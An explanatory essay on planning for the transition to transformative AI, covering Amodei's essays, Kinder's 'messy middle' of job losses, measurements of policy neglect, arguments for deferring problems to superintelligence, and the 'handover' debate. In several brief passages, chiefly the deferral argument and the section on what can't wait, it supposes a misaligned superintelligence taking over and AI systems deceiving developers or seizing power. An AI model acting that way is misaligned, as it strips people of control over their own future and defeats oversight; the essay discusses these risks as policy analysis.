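# Governing the transition to a world changed by transformative technology

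## What a transitional period is

A transitional period is the time between the first large social effects of a new technology and the settling of a new social order around it. The mechanisation of farming is one example. Some 250 years ago about 90 per cent of Americans lived on farms, and the share is now in the low single digits, according to *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) by Dario Amodei, head of the artificial intelligence (AI) company Anthropic. During the transition, machines gradually took over farm work, and people left the land for factory jobs before anyone could have said what life in an industrial country would be like.

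Most current debate about transitional periods concerns AI. Many people who build or study AI expect it to cause an upheaval at least as large as industrialisation. Some write about the world they hope for or fear afterwards, and others write about the years in between. They disagree about whether planning should start from the eventual outcome or from the transition.

### The basic terms

A *transformative technology* changes the economy and society on the scale of farming or industrialisation. Steam power did this, but cryptocurrency so far has not. Amodei draws a similar contrast in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), recalling that policymakers long saw AI as another consumer app or cryptocurrency, while he and others expected it to rank with nuclear weapons and the industrial revolution.

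An *end state* is the settled social order that people expect once a technological change is complete. Their expectation can be badly wrong. For someone in 1780, the end state might have been a country of cities and wage labour with hardly any farmers. For someone today, it might be an economy in which machines do nearly all the work and people live off the proceeds.

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through firms, households and institutions after its invention. Writing appeared around 3200 BCE and took centuries to spread, as Makrehchi (2025) notes in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*; printing took decades. AI has spread faster. At least half of workers already use it in their jobs, some without their employers' knowledge, according to Conversable Economist's *AI and Jobs Interview with David Autor* (2026). A technology can still be widely used well before it has wide effects.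 ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) describes a study in which researchers thought AI could reach a success rate of 80 to 95 per cent on most of the work tasks they examined by 2029, to a minimally sufficient standard. They expected the effect on the workforce to build gradually, leaving people some time to adapt.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans do. "General" means that a single system could take over from an accountant, a lawyer and a programmer without being rebuilt for each job. In *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, Dickens (2026) criticizes animal-welfare campaigners for thinking of AGI only as a way to speed up cultivated-meat research, when it would also be better at campaigning than any of them.

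Amodei avoids the term "AGI", which he finds imprecise and loaded with science fiction, and uses "powerful AI" instead. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can use a computer as a remote worker would, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. This is a higher bar than AGI, since a machine could do ordinary office work without being smarter than Nobel laureates.

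*Superintelligence* is further up the same scale. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, defines it as AI that far exceeds the best humans across all domains. Dickens suggests that superhuman AI working at 100 times human speed could take about five years to develop technologies that might take people as long as 500. The word has had a looser official use since September 2026, when an American executive order renamed AI "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies, as reported in The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). A federal document that uses the phrase may therefore be referring only to an ordinary chatbot.

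### The same technology in two essays

Amodei has written at length about both the end state and the transition to it, using the same definition of powerful AI each time. Comparing the two pieces shows how much an author's choice of subject changes what they notice.

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes what the world might look like if everything goes right. He sets aside when powerful AI will arrive and considers the five to ten years after it does. In that time, most diseases could be defeated, billions of people could leave poverty, and liberal democracy could recover its strength. He doesn't expect any of this overnight, because cells take time to grow, clinical trials need patients and time, and some questions can't be answered without new data, however intelligent the AI is.

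The 2024 essay gives a rough timetable but much less detail on how people would live during it. Amodei argues that comparative advantage will keep humans useful for a while, because even if AI is better at everything, people can specialise in whatever they are least bad at. Eventually, he argues, this will stop holding and society will need a new economic arrangement. He mentions a universal basic income, or an economy of AI systems that gives resources to humans, but admits that nobody has yet envisioned the answer well. For reassurance, he points out that civilisation has already "successfully navigated" the moves from hunting to farming, then to feudalism, then to industry. These moves spanned several thousand years, and he doesn't say how long each one took or who suffered from it, so it is hard to assess how successful they were.

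*The Adolescence of Technology* is about what that sentence leaves out. Amodei published the essay on 26 January 2026. It is 20,000 words long (Kahn, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, 2026), and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called it a sequel to the earlier piece. It opens with a scene from *Contact*, the film of Carl Sagan's novel. A panel choosing humanity's representative to an alien civilisation asks an astronomer what single question she would put to the aliens, and she says she would ask, "how did you survive this technological adolescence without destroying yourself?" Amodei writes that his earlier essay was about a civilisation that had reached adulthood, and this one is about the rite of passage.

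He then asks the reader to imagine being national security adviser to a major state when, around 2027, a country of 50 million people appears, all of them more capable than any Nobel laureate and thinking much faster than everyone else. The adviser would want to know whether the newcomers were hostile, and whether terrorists or a dictator could put them to work. Even a peaceful country might wreck the labour market just by being so productive, and the pace of change might destabilise societies in ways nobody foresaw.

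The remedies also differ in kind, and many are temporary. Amodei wants democracies to keep advanced chips from autocracies for a few years and use the lead to build AI more carefully. He wants companies to find new roles for staff before they resort to layoffs, and governments to tax the gains. He hopes the labour measures will gain enough time for AI itself to help redesign markets. He returns to comparative advantage but finds less comfort in it, because if AI is thousands of times more productive than a person, small transaction costs could make trading with people pointless. The two essays don't flatly contradict each other on this, since both expect comparative advantage to stop protecting workers eventually. But the 2024 essay expected the period before a new arrangement to be mostly good for workers, while the later one expects a shock "unprecedented in size".

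The adolescence metaphor is somewhat suspect because it implies that the transition has a known ending. Teenagers nearly always become adults, at a fairly predictable age, and there are plenty of adults around to show them what that means. No society has completed a transition to powerful AI, so there is no comparable evidence of how one ends.

In January, Amodei thought that substantially slowing the technology was untenable. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he was calling on companies to slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work could catch up, though he still opposed a halt. Whether a slower transition is safer depends partly on whether the danger builds up the longer the transition lasts (a state risk) or comes from making the transition itself (a step risk).

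### Where a transition begins and ends

The definition of a transitional period needs two dates, and nobody can fix either of them with confidence.

MacAskill wrote in January 2026 that the transition to superintelligence "is beginning now". Molly Kinder, who has studied AI and work at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, similarly thinks the United States is now entering the second of three "Realities" she describes in *The messy middle* (2026). Reality 1 is today, with alarming headlines and a labour market that is mostly fine. Reality 2, the messy middle, is a period of job losses that comes before Reality 3, a world in which AI and robots can do essentially everything.

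The employment data don't clearly show whether the transition has begun. One study reviewed in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* found that unemployment had risen less in occupations more exposed to AI. Another found that job postings had fallen more in exposed occupations, but the fall began in 2022, which is early for AI to be the cause. The transition is well under way if it starts when people adopt the technology, but the definition requires large social effects, and by that standard it had arguably barely begun when those researchers were writing.

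An economy does not change all at once. Axios reported in January 2026 that AI was doing 90 per cent of the programming behind Anthropic's products. Kinder contrasts such cases with an ordinary airport, which needs pilots, gate agents, baggage loaders, cooks, wheelchair attendants and maintenance workers. She doubts that most of those jobs will go within ten years. In medicine, by Amodei's figures, a drug candidate typically spends seven or eight years in the regulatory pipeline, however quickly it was discovered. Some parts of a country's economy can therefore have completed the transition while others are still going through it or have yet to begin.

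The end is even harder to date. Kinder reproduces a chart by the economists Deming and Summers that tracks American occupations over 150 years. Farm work shrinks for a century, factory work and office support each rise and then fall, and professional and managerial work grows throughout. The chart shows no plateau that one could call the settled industrial order.

Makrehchi is more hopeful, arguing that every past upheaval was eventually absorbed into new institutions. That may be so, but the examples include nuclear weapons. Treaties and deterrence have contained these since 1945 without removing the danger, so an arrangement can last for decades without being settled. If Dickens is right that superintelligence would follow soon after AGI, society would also have little time to settle around AGI before it had to cope with superintelligence.

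People who disagree about how long the transition will last are often timing different periods. Dickens writes of a "probably short" transition between 2026 and AGI. The five to ten years in Amodei's 2024 essay start when powerful AI arrives. Kinder's messy middle lasts until machines can do the airport jobs too, which she thinks could take decades. Some of the apparent disagreement disappears once each writer's start and end points are clear, but some of it is real. Dickens thinks that even AI no cleverer than a very able human would push unemployment close to 100 per cent, while Kinder expects the physical economy to keep needing people for a long while.

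### Four separate claims

Kinder's essay also makes four claims about transitions that are easy to confuse. She holds that almost nobody is planning for the messy middle, that it will be painful, that it will determine what kind of society emerges, and that good management could make it go better. Evidence for one claim may not support the others, so the sections below test each in turn.

Checking the claim that transitions are *neglected* means looking at what governments, companies and researchers spend their time on. Kinder feels that her subject has been overlooked, and MacAskill similarly complains that he finds almost no positive vision of life after superintelligence.

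Whether transitions are *harmful to those living through them* depends on what happens to people's wages, health and security, which national averages can conceal. Kinder calculates that the United States lost roughly 8 million manufacturing jobs over about three decades, while the economy as a whole added more than five times that number. Many factory towns saw no net gain, even though the country did.

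However painful a transition is, it might have little effect on the order that follows or fix that order for centuries. So the claim that transitions *shape what follows* needs evidence beyond the hardship they cause. Kinder offers the example of post-war Britain and West Germany, which had reached similar incomes per head by 1970 but had different politics and welfare states. The example is suggestive, though the two countries also differed in many ways before the war. Dickens takes nearly the opposite view, at least of politics, and sees no obvious way for the political forces of 2026 to keep their influence once AGI exists.

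The last claim is that transitions can be *governed*. It bears most directly on what people should do, because a transition could be neglected, cruel and decisive and still be beyond anyone's power to steer, in which case planning for it would achieve very little. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He had also warned in June that AI could go from amusing toy to country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act.

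Others would start planning from the end state, because they hold that nobody can regulate or react sensibly without knowing what they are aiming for, as the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) puts it. MacAskill would aim at an intermediate goal he calls viatopia, a society on track for a very good future, whatever that future turns out to be. Advocates of piecemeal reform, which the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering", would solve the most urgent problems one at a time, without a picture of the final society.

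## The case that the transition is neglected

Kinder wrote her essay partly out of frustration with conversations about AI and jobs. When she said she was looking for policies for the years of partial automation, people would answer that society was going straight to a universal basic income big enough to replace everyone's wages. She describes these exchanges in a June 2026 Platformer interview, *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, where she also credits the three Realities scheme to a colleague, Palak Shah.

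According to Kinder, technologists usually say that any government policy on job losses now would be premature because full automation is about to arrive anyway, and they propose sharing out the wealth once it has. She argues that both answers skip the years in between, when most people would still have jobs but some of the best-paid ones would be disappearing.

Her example of how this could happen is a large law firm, where junior lawyers review documents and draft contracts, managers supervise them, and partners take the profits. If AI can do the drafting and reviewing, the firm might keep all its partners, earn more per partner and hire very few juniors. People who would have spent ten years working their way up would never be hired, so they wouldn't appear in any count of layoffs. Kinder accepts that cheaper legal work might create so much demand that firms go on hiring, as has happened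 in some industries. She treats this as an open empirical question but doesn't want to wait fifteen years for the answer.

The evidence for her picture is thin so far, as her own research with the Yale Budget Lab confirms. The two people whose stories open her essay lost their jobs for reasons other than AI. One, a senior official at the American aid agency USAID, had earned about $200,000 a year and was considering a teaching job at around $80,000. The other, a laid-off semiconductor engineer in his sixties, was driving for Uber and earning $30,000 to $40,000. Their stories show how far a specialised professional's income can fall after a job loss, but not how likely AI is to cause one.

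A lot also depends on how long Reality 2 lasts. Kinder puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects Reality 3 within five or ten years. Dickens, who thinks AGI would leave almost everyone unemployed, could reply that a new apprenticeship scheme would hardly have started before the jobs it trained people for disappeared. If he is right about the timing, the technologists who skip Reality 2 are making a reasonable choice about where to focus, but if the stage lasts for decades, they are ignoring a period that would cover most of a person's working life.

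### What a long-run average leaves out

Kinder's technologists skip the transition when they look ahead, and it is just as easy to skip one when looking back. *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, opens by observing that long-term progress has tended to make lives longer, freer and more prosperous. In 2026 the risk researcher David Manheim objected that this passes over the transitions, when the people directly affected may suffer for generations, though he doesn't dispute the trend. He believes that farming and industrialisation both harmed most of those they first affected, and he sees no reason why benefits to remote descendants should have consoled them.

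This is a little unfair to Ord, who grants in the same passage that there were "substantial ups and downs", and whose argument doesn't need progress to have been painless. Ord asks what would happen if every kind of progress moved forward by one year. Suppose quality of life rises until humanity ends. If the end has a fixed date, such as the day an asteroid hits, the advance removes one year at today's quality and adds one at the final quality, which could be much higher. But if progress itself causes the end, perhaps through a weapon that anyone can build, the end also comes a year sooner, so humanity loses a year at today's quality and gains nothing. Ord concludes that nobody can say whether faster progress is good without a view on what will end humanity, and that the historical record of rising living standards doesn't settle the question.

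If there is a terrible half-century in the middle of the curve, moving everything forward by a year makes it start a year earlier but doesn't change its length or depth, so it cancels out when one compares the totals. Ord's conclusion therefore still holds. Manheim's point holds too, because the totals are the same whoever has to live through those fifty years. He notes that this way of counting assumes that only the sum of wellbeing matters (total utilitarianism) and that the present matters no more than the future. A person who cares more about people now alive, including themselves, has grounds to object.

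Manheim concedes that vaccines and sanitation did good almost at once, and that farming and industry are poor evidence for his idea because he drew the idea from them. He still offers two-to-one odds that, if transhumanists agree in 2040 that superintelligence has brought at least a moderately good future, there will also be wide agreement that AI was clearly doing more harm than good for some period along the way.

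All this bears more directly on whether transitions are harmful than on whether people neglect them. A government could know exactly how badly the early factory towns fared and still make no plans for the next upheaval. But Manheim does offer a reason why well-informed people might not see a problem. They have learned their history from a graph on which the ruin of a generation appears as a small dip.

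### Preparing for a world that no longer exists

While Kinder and Manheim are concerned for the people who live through the transition, Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that even someone who cares only about how AGI turns out has a reason to study the years before it. AI could change economic growth, scientific research, the control of armies and how people get information, and these changes won't all come at once. The early ones will affect who holds power and what tools are available when the later ones arrive. A plan that assumes an otherwise normal world could therefore be useless by the time anyone needs it.

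The essay compares three hypothetical paths. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets it improve itself very rapidly, and the world suddenly faces superintelligence. In a "turbocharged economy", AI takes on increasingly ambitious tasks across many industries, and the intelligence explosion comes later. In "epistemics first", AI gradually becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. By the time it can do large tasks alone, it already helps determine what people see and trust.

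Suppose that in 2026 some researchers write a plan for the arrival of AGI. It relies on a small team of officials in one ministry to license the largest AI projects, with advice from experts they already know. This might work on the silent path, since the ministry, the officials and the experts would be much the same as they are today.

On the turbocharged path, AGI arrives in a country where many people have already lost their jobs and AI has produced new billionaires and trillionaires. AI has become a far bigger political issue, so a different party may be running the ministry, and its officials may no longer be able to keep up with what companies are doing. The researchers could have predicted every technical detail of AGI correctly and still have written a plan for people who have left office. Their plan might also have been too timid, because an expensive safety programme that no parliament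 would fund in 2026 could be popular once voters are frightened or angry about AI. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, a fuller version of the same essay, recommends contingency plans for governments that can't keep pace with private groups. Those plans would make little sense on the silent path.

Some preparation would remain useful however the transition unfolds. For example, a reliable method for checking whether an AI system is deceiving its developers would be useful whoever was in government. The argument applies most strongly to plans that depend on particular institutions or on today's public opinion, which are common in AI policy.

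One objection is that AGI matters most, so people should concentrate on it and ignore the rest. Forethought sees this as a bet on something close to the silent path. The bet might be worthwhile if AGI comes too quickly for other uses of AI to spread, or if outsiders can do the most good on that path because hardly anyone else would be focused on it. Forethought doubts both. Technologies seldom improve in a single jump, so the systems that come before AGI should be good enough to change a lot. People can also adopt a technology very quickly once it is good enough. About three years after ChatGPT's launch, roughly a billion people were using chatbots every week. Still, Forethought accepts that concentrating on the silent path isn't clearly wrong.

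Another argument for focusing on the first big change is that only people alive before it can prepare for it, while later researchers, who will probably be more numerous and have AI to help them, can prepare for later changes. This is persuasive up to a point, but it fails for later dangers that take many years to prepare for, as the essay acknowledges. Small changes will also usually come before large ones, so the earliest change may not be worth much effort. The essay also gives no probabilities for its three paths. If nobody can forecast the order of events better than chance, knowing that the order matters helps little, except as a reason to prefer plans that would work in several different worlds.

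### Why people might overlook it

Forethought suspects that the silent path gets too much attention because it is easier to picture than a world that AI has already transformed. The same goes for end states in general. A philosopher or an economist can derive a good deal from the premise that machines do all the work. An equally useful description of 2031 would have to specify which jobs had gone, who was in government and what the courts had decided about AI agents, and most of it would probably turn out wrong. People are bad at predicting such changes even over short periods. The essay's longer version gives the example of lockdowns, which went from unthinkable to normal in many Western countries within a few months in 2020.

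Another possible reason is that nobody in particular is responsible for the transition. The political scientist Allan Dafoe called the possibility of a radical transformation by AI "strikingly neglected" and blamed this partly on externalities, meaning costs and benefits that fall on people other than the decision-makers. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) points out that the consequences of AI cross borders and generations. A government that prepares well pays for all of the preparation but gets only part of the benefit, so it has a reason to leave the work to others.

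Universities may have a similar gap. Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, divides people who study AI into "presentists", who want to work on existing systems, and "futurists", who want to work on human-level AI and beyond. He worries that the period in between could be a "dead zone", too uncertain to interest presentists and not momentous enough for futurists. He also reports a suggestion by the legal scholar Edward Parson and colleagues that researchers' disciplines and methods lead them to focus on one end or the other. Computer scientists can test existing systems and philosophers can reason about hypothetical ones, but it is less clear how either should study a system that is eight years away.

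The public argument may not help either. Kinder likens it to a seesaw, with one side announcing an apocalypse and the other answering that there is nothing to see. *Enough Debate about the AI Jobpocalypse* (2026), an episode of the Center for Humane Technology's podcast *Your Undivided Attention*, goes further and blames this debate for the absence of planning. That seems too strong. The debate about outcomes is worth having, because how much to spend on retraining depends on whether there will be jobs to retrain for. But some measures make sense whichever side is right, and Kinder counts a stronger safety net among them.

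### How much planning there already is

These explanations assume that the transition is neglected, which is not certain. In one respect the claim is plainly false, because scholars of AI governance put the transition at the centre of their field from early on. In 2018 Dafoe defined the field as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI. His agenda includes inequality and job displacement. He also asks readers to imagine that a leading laboratory expects superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, and to work out what they would need to know and do by then.

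By then Dafoe had also been working with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carrick Flynn on a paper they first drafted in 2016. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) lists the properties that good policy should have if superintelligence is coming. One is "non-turbulence", which means that policy should keep order and soften the disruption. Rapid change could cause old agreements to break down, and legislators might rush through bad rules or fail to update good ones. The paper also discusses what is owed to people who bear the risk without having chosen it, such as a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would share in any catastrophe, so fairness requires that she also share in the benefits if things go well.

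So the founders of the field did think about the transition, though mostly about its most extreme dangers. Dafoe states that his agenda concentrates on extreme risks. Bostrom and colleagues assume machines that can do nearly all human work, and they leave concrete policies to others. Both papers are broad enough to cover Kinder's example of the junior lawyer who isn't hired, but neither contains much that would help her.

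Recent work on the next few years has a similar slant. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI and lists about 400 research questions. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes the approach to superintelligence in detail. In a conversation with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo discusses an episode in which Chinese spies steal a powerful American model before AGI exists. These writers do examine the transition, but mainly as the time when a catastrophe becomes likely or avoidable, whereas Kinder's concern is whether people can still pay their mortgages.

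Serious money is now going into helping workers through the transition. In June 2026, Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former governor of Indiana, launched RAISE US, a nonprofit to help American workers move into new careers. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that it started with more than $500 million and is working first with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Boak also remarks that America has been rushing into AI without much of a plan, and the size of the fund partly supports him. Spread over an American workforce of about 170 million, $500 million is roughly three dollars per worker. That is enough for the pilot schemes the founders intend, but far too little for a national transition.

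Kinder's position has narrowed as this activity has grown. Her essay complained that almost nobody was planning, but by June she was telling Platformer that the country was drowning in analysis but short of answers. *It's Time to Build the Breakwater* (Kinder, 2026), published in December when she launched her own organisation, describes an existing policy response of counting job losses, improving the safety net and retraining workers. She supports all three measures but objects that they don't ensure there will be good jobs for the retrained. This criticism of the plans' quality is easier to defend than the claim that there are no plans.

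### Has anyone measured the neglect?

Researchers have said for years that the medium term is neglected, usually based on their own reading of the literature. Harvard Law School's *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, by Parson and colleagues, argues that the period when AI might transform society while remaining mostly under human control gets much less attention than the periods before and after it. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, blame the habit of sorting AI issues into near-term and long-term. These labels conflate how advanced a technology is with how far off its effects are, so people may forget that a fairly ordinary system can have large effects decades later. Baum came closest to counting the relevant publications. He knew of only two, both by Parson and colleagues, that explicitly treated medium-term AI as deserving attention of its own.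 More have appeared since.

More systematic counts exist, but they sort documents by topic. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) covers more than 1,000 documents from AGORA, a collection of AI-related laws, standards and other rules kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Security, privacy and transparency are among the topics covered most often. Economic and cultural devaluation and the centralisation of power are among those covered least often, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project. Kinder and Forethought expect these problems in the middle years, so the result supports their argument.

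It supports them only weakly, though. A language model did the classifying, and CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, an account of the pilot, reports that the researchers chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on just six documents. More fundamentally, a collection of AI rules would presumably leave out an ordinary law on unemployment insurance, even though that law might help a laid-off paralegal more than any rule written specifically for AI.

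Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 governance instruments against 29 types of risk, from zero if an instrument ignored the risk to three if it contained both measures and enforcement. The average was 0.64, and the instruments left economic and societal risks almost entirely unaddressed. These are one person's scores, but they show the same gap as the larger project.

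*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability account for about 20 per cent of companies' papers and 14 per cent of universities'. Most of the companies' safety and reliability work is on testing models and on alignment, which means getting AI to do what its developers intend. Policy and the risks that appear after a product's release have consistently had low priority. A transition consists largely of what happens after release, so this too fits the claim that the transition is neglected, at least by companies.

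None of these projects records which years a document is about. A direct test would sample plans and record the period each one covers, its assumptions about the surrounding world, and whether anyone has the money and authority to carry it out. Until someone does that, the claim of neglect is strongest for law, where two separate scorings show little on the economic and social effects of AI, and weakest for research on catastrophic risk, which has dealt with the transition from the beginning. Forethought's complaint that few people study which changes will come first remains an informed impression, and a footnote in the essay lists a couple of exceptions.

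## The case for planning for the end state first

Some people who expect superintelligence soon think the transition is neglected because it doesn't deserve much attention. Dickens argues along these lines in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, written in March 2026 for fellow campaigners against factory farming. He considers only two futures plausible. In one, AI progress slows, either because it hits a natural limit or because people decide to stop until they know how to make AI safe. In the other, superintelligence makes the world so strange that hardly any present industry or institution survives in a familiar form. He rules out an in-between future in which AI transforms society but factory farms carry on.

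If he is right, planning for the transition is a poor use of effort either way. If AI stalls, there will be no great upheaval to plan for, and campaigners can stick to their ordinary work. If it doesn't, the upheaval will soon be over, and anything designed for it will stop being useful.

### Work that soon expires

Dickens takes one of his examples from *Request for Proposals for AI x Animals*, a call for funding applications whose organisers wanted to support AI literacy workshops for charity staff, among other things. They expected basic skills to make campaigners more productive immediately and to help the movement cope with a world transformed by AI. Dickens thinks such projects have "an expiration date", though he doesn't dismiss them altogether. He recalls that in 2023 people had to learn special ways of wording their requests to get good work from a chatbot, and that by 2026 they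 didn't. As AI improves, its users have less to learn, and once it can do a charity's work better than the staff can, their skill at using it won't matter.

He has a similar complaint about forecasts for cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells. Some campaigners expect AGI to solve the technical problems while the farm lobby keeps getting the product banned. One analysis he quotes assumed that existing institutions would continue, because that at least left something to analyse. He replies that expecting no change in government is also a prediction.

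He borrows an analogy from Kokotajlo to convey how fast things could move. Someone lives in England from 1520 to 2020 at a hundredth of normal speed, so the five centuries feel like five years. The first year brings religious turmoil, but people still read by candlelight in December. Railways arrive in January of the fourth year, and by the end of that year there are telephones, cars, aeroplanes and machine guns. A student who started a three-month course in canal management that January would finish it in a country full of railways.

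Work that AGI will make obsolete can still be worth doing if its benefits come quickly. An eight-hour workshop that saves each participant an hour a week makes up the time in two months, so it would be a waste only if AGI were very close. A programme that trains policy experts over ten years is at much greater risk of being wasted.

James Özden, commenting on Dickens's essay, doubts that campaigners should change their plans much even if Dickens is right about the future. In a world that strange, they probably couldn't do anything now that would predictably help animals, so most of their influence lies in worlds where AI develops slowly. If they put the chance of a strange world at 80 per cent but can't affect what happens there, they should plan entirely for the other 20 per cent. Dickens sees some merit in this, and replies that he was criticising only forecasts that combine revolutionary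 AI with an otherwise unchanged society, not traditional advocacy.

The claim that there are only two futures is more doubtful. Another commenter, Hodz, points out that the slowdown Dickens allows for covers many possible worlds, including some where AI has replaced every programmer but can't do laboratory work or investigative journalism. Such a society would be transformed without having superintelligence, and it could last. Dickens answers that this is virtually impossible, because programming and mathematics are the skills that AI research needs. An AI that had mastered them would speed up the development of AI that could do everything else.

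*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) likewise argues that AI won't stop at the human level. Part of its evidence is Go, where within a year AI went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one to the strongest. This is good evidence that AI can pass quickly through the human range in a single skill, but weaker evidence about a whole economy, because AI could take a year to master each skill and still master the last decades after the first.

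Even if the end state comes soon, people can't plan for it without knowing something about it. A commenter called titotal imagines how confused someone from 1965 would be by a future with powerful pocket computers in which no astronaut has gone further than the Moon. Dickens himself thinks it nearly impossible to work out what strategies campaigners should follow after AGI, just as nobody can predict Magnus Carlsen's chess moves without being good enough to beat him. He would rather plan mainly for the AI that will bring about the end state, by asking how likely an aligned AI is to treat animals well and how people could widen the range of beings it cares about.

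### The argument for deferral

Others apply the same thinking to far more than animal welfare. The general argument goes roughly like this:

1. Many of the problems that people now worry about, such as how to share out resources in space, will become pressing only once superintelligence exists.
2. If that superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over, and preparations for those problems will count for nothing.
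3. If it is aligned, it will solve them better and faster than people can.
4. Work on those problems today therefore makes little difference in either case. Work on alignment does make a difference, because it affects which case comes about.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, set out this argument to answer it, but they concede that it is often right. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, someone searching for new drugs by hand makes a difference only until the AI arrives. They would also leave most preparation for nanotechnology until later, since they expect the technology to come late in the process.

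Bostrom has applied the idea to his own profession. He told the interviewer Johnathan Bi that since his late teens he has thought of philosophy as having a deadline, because superintelligent AI or cognitively enhanced humans would eventually make present efforts obsolete. The last chapter of his book *Superintelligence* gives the reasoning, which *Superintelligence 29* summarises for a reading group. A discovery lets people know something sooner than they otherwise would. If a mathematician proves a theorem in 2030 that a machine would have proved in 2035, the world has the theorem five years earlier, which is usually worth little. Knowing five years sooner how to make superintelligence safe could be worth a great deal. Bostrom therefore recommends working on time-sensitive problems and leaving the rest to better-equipped successors.

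The successors might also have better motives. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* concedes that most people care little about wild animals or the welfare of AI systems. An aligned superintelligence might handle these issues better than humans would, even if nobody directed it to.

### What can't wait

The argument works only for problems that can be left until superintelligence can help solve them, and MacAskill and Moorhouse describe some that could arise sooner. A group of people could use AI well short of superintelligence to take complete control of a country or an AI company. The group would then also control superintelligence when it arrived, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before the danger of an AI seizing power for itself, because a takeover is easier with the help of people who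 already have some power.

*Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* reaches a similar conclusion by considering what "aligned" would mean. If a superintelligence has fixed values, people must settle the moral questions beforehand, because they won't be able to correct a mistake later. If it is corrigible, meaning it obeys its controllers and lets them change its goals, people can keep thinking about morality with its help, but whoever gets access first could use it to take over the world.

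In the comments, a reader who defends deferral argues that an AI fully aligned with you would act on everything you care about, from animals to unemployment, leaving only a political struggle over whose values the AI is given. The essayist replies that power-hungry people would win that struggle. Both now accept that there is a political problem to solve before superintelligence arrives, whereas the original argument for deferral included only a technical one.

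The best opportunity to solve a problem may pass before the problem becomes urgent. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China each promising that, if it gets superintelligence first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both could gain from this agreement while neither knows who will win. A guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources is the same on average as a 20 per cent chance of having all of them, but a government would probably prefer the guarantee, because the first fifth matters more to it than the last. For instance, if value rises with the square root of a country's share, the guarantee is worth about 0.45 on a scale where everything is worth 1, and the gamble is worth only 0.2. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to agree, because it would be giving away what it already holds.

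But the promise helps only if the winner has to keep it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit elsewhere in the paper that commitments to share power would be very hard to make credible. They suggest that AI could help make them credible, which partly restores the argument for deferral.

Present choices also affect who will have access to superintelligent help and what that help will be like. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, American and British civil servants doing sensitive work couldn't easily use the most powerful publicly available models in March 2025. If such restrictions remain, a ministry could face a crisis without advice that everyone else has. Developers also influence whether an AI adviser would help a politician pursue narrow self-interest or refuse to, and whether it would flatter the politician's opinions or question them.

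In discussing workshops, Dickens assumes that better AI will be easier to use, and so far that has been true of writing prompts. But an official who isn't allowed to use a system, or doesn't trust it, gains nothing when it becomes easier to use. For this reason, MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start training staff now. A workshop on how to phrase questions would soon be out of date, but one that led a department to rewrite its security rules might matter more as AI improved.

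### Letting AI decide

The deferral argument assumes that a sufficiently intelligent machine can solve later problems. That is true of some problems, such as finding a new drug, because whether a drug works doesn't depend on who discovers it. But how to divide up resources in space, or which rights to give digital minds, depends partly on what people are willing to live with. Leaving such questions to AI is already a choice about human self-government.

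In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) objects to the most extreme form of this choice, known as "handover", in which humanity cedes control of its future to a godlike AI and lives on in comfort. Teslo finds it difficult to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. She recounts a conversation with someone at a big AI company who didn't prefer this outcome but could see no other option once superintelligence existed. She also quotes Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, who would rather let a fully aligned, godlike AI choose its own direction for humanity.

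A supporter of deferral could reply that people can seek a superintelligence's advice without surrendering power, by having it draw up options and then voting on them. That would answer Teslo if humans could keep the final say over something much cleverer and faster than they are, but nobody has yet shown how. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks most AI companies and their leaders know that handover is deeply unwanted. He knows of no alternative that is both stable and better, except not building superintelligence. Amodei has also rejected handover, but in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) considers support for it a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover.

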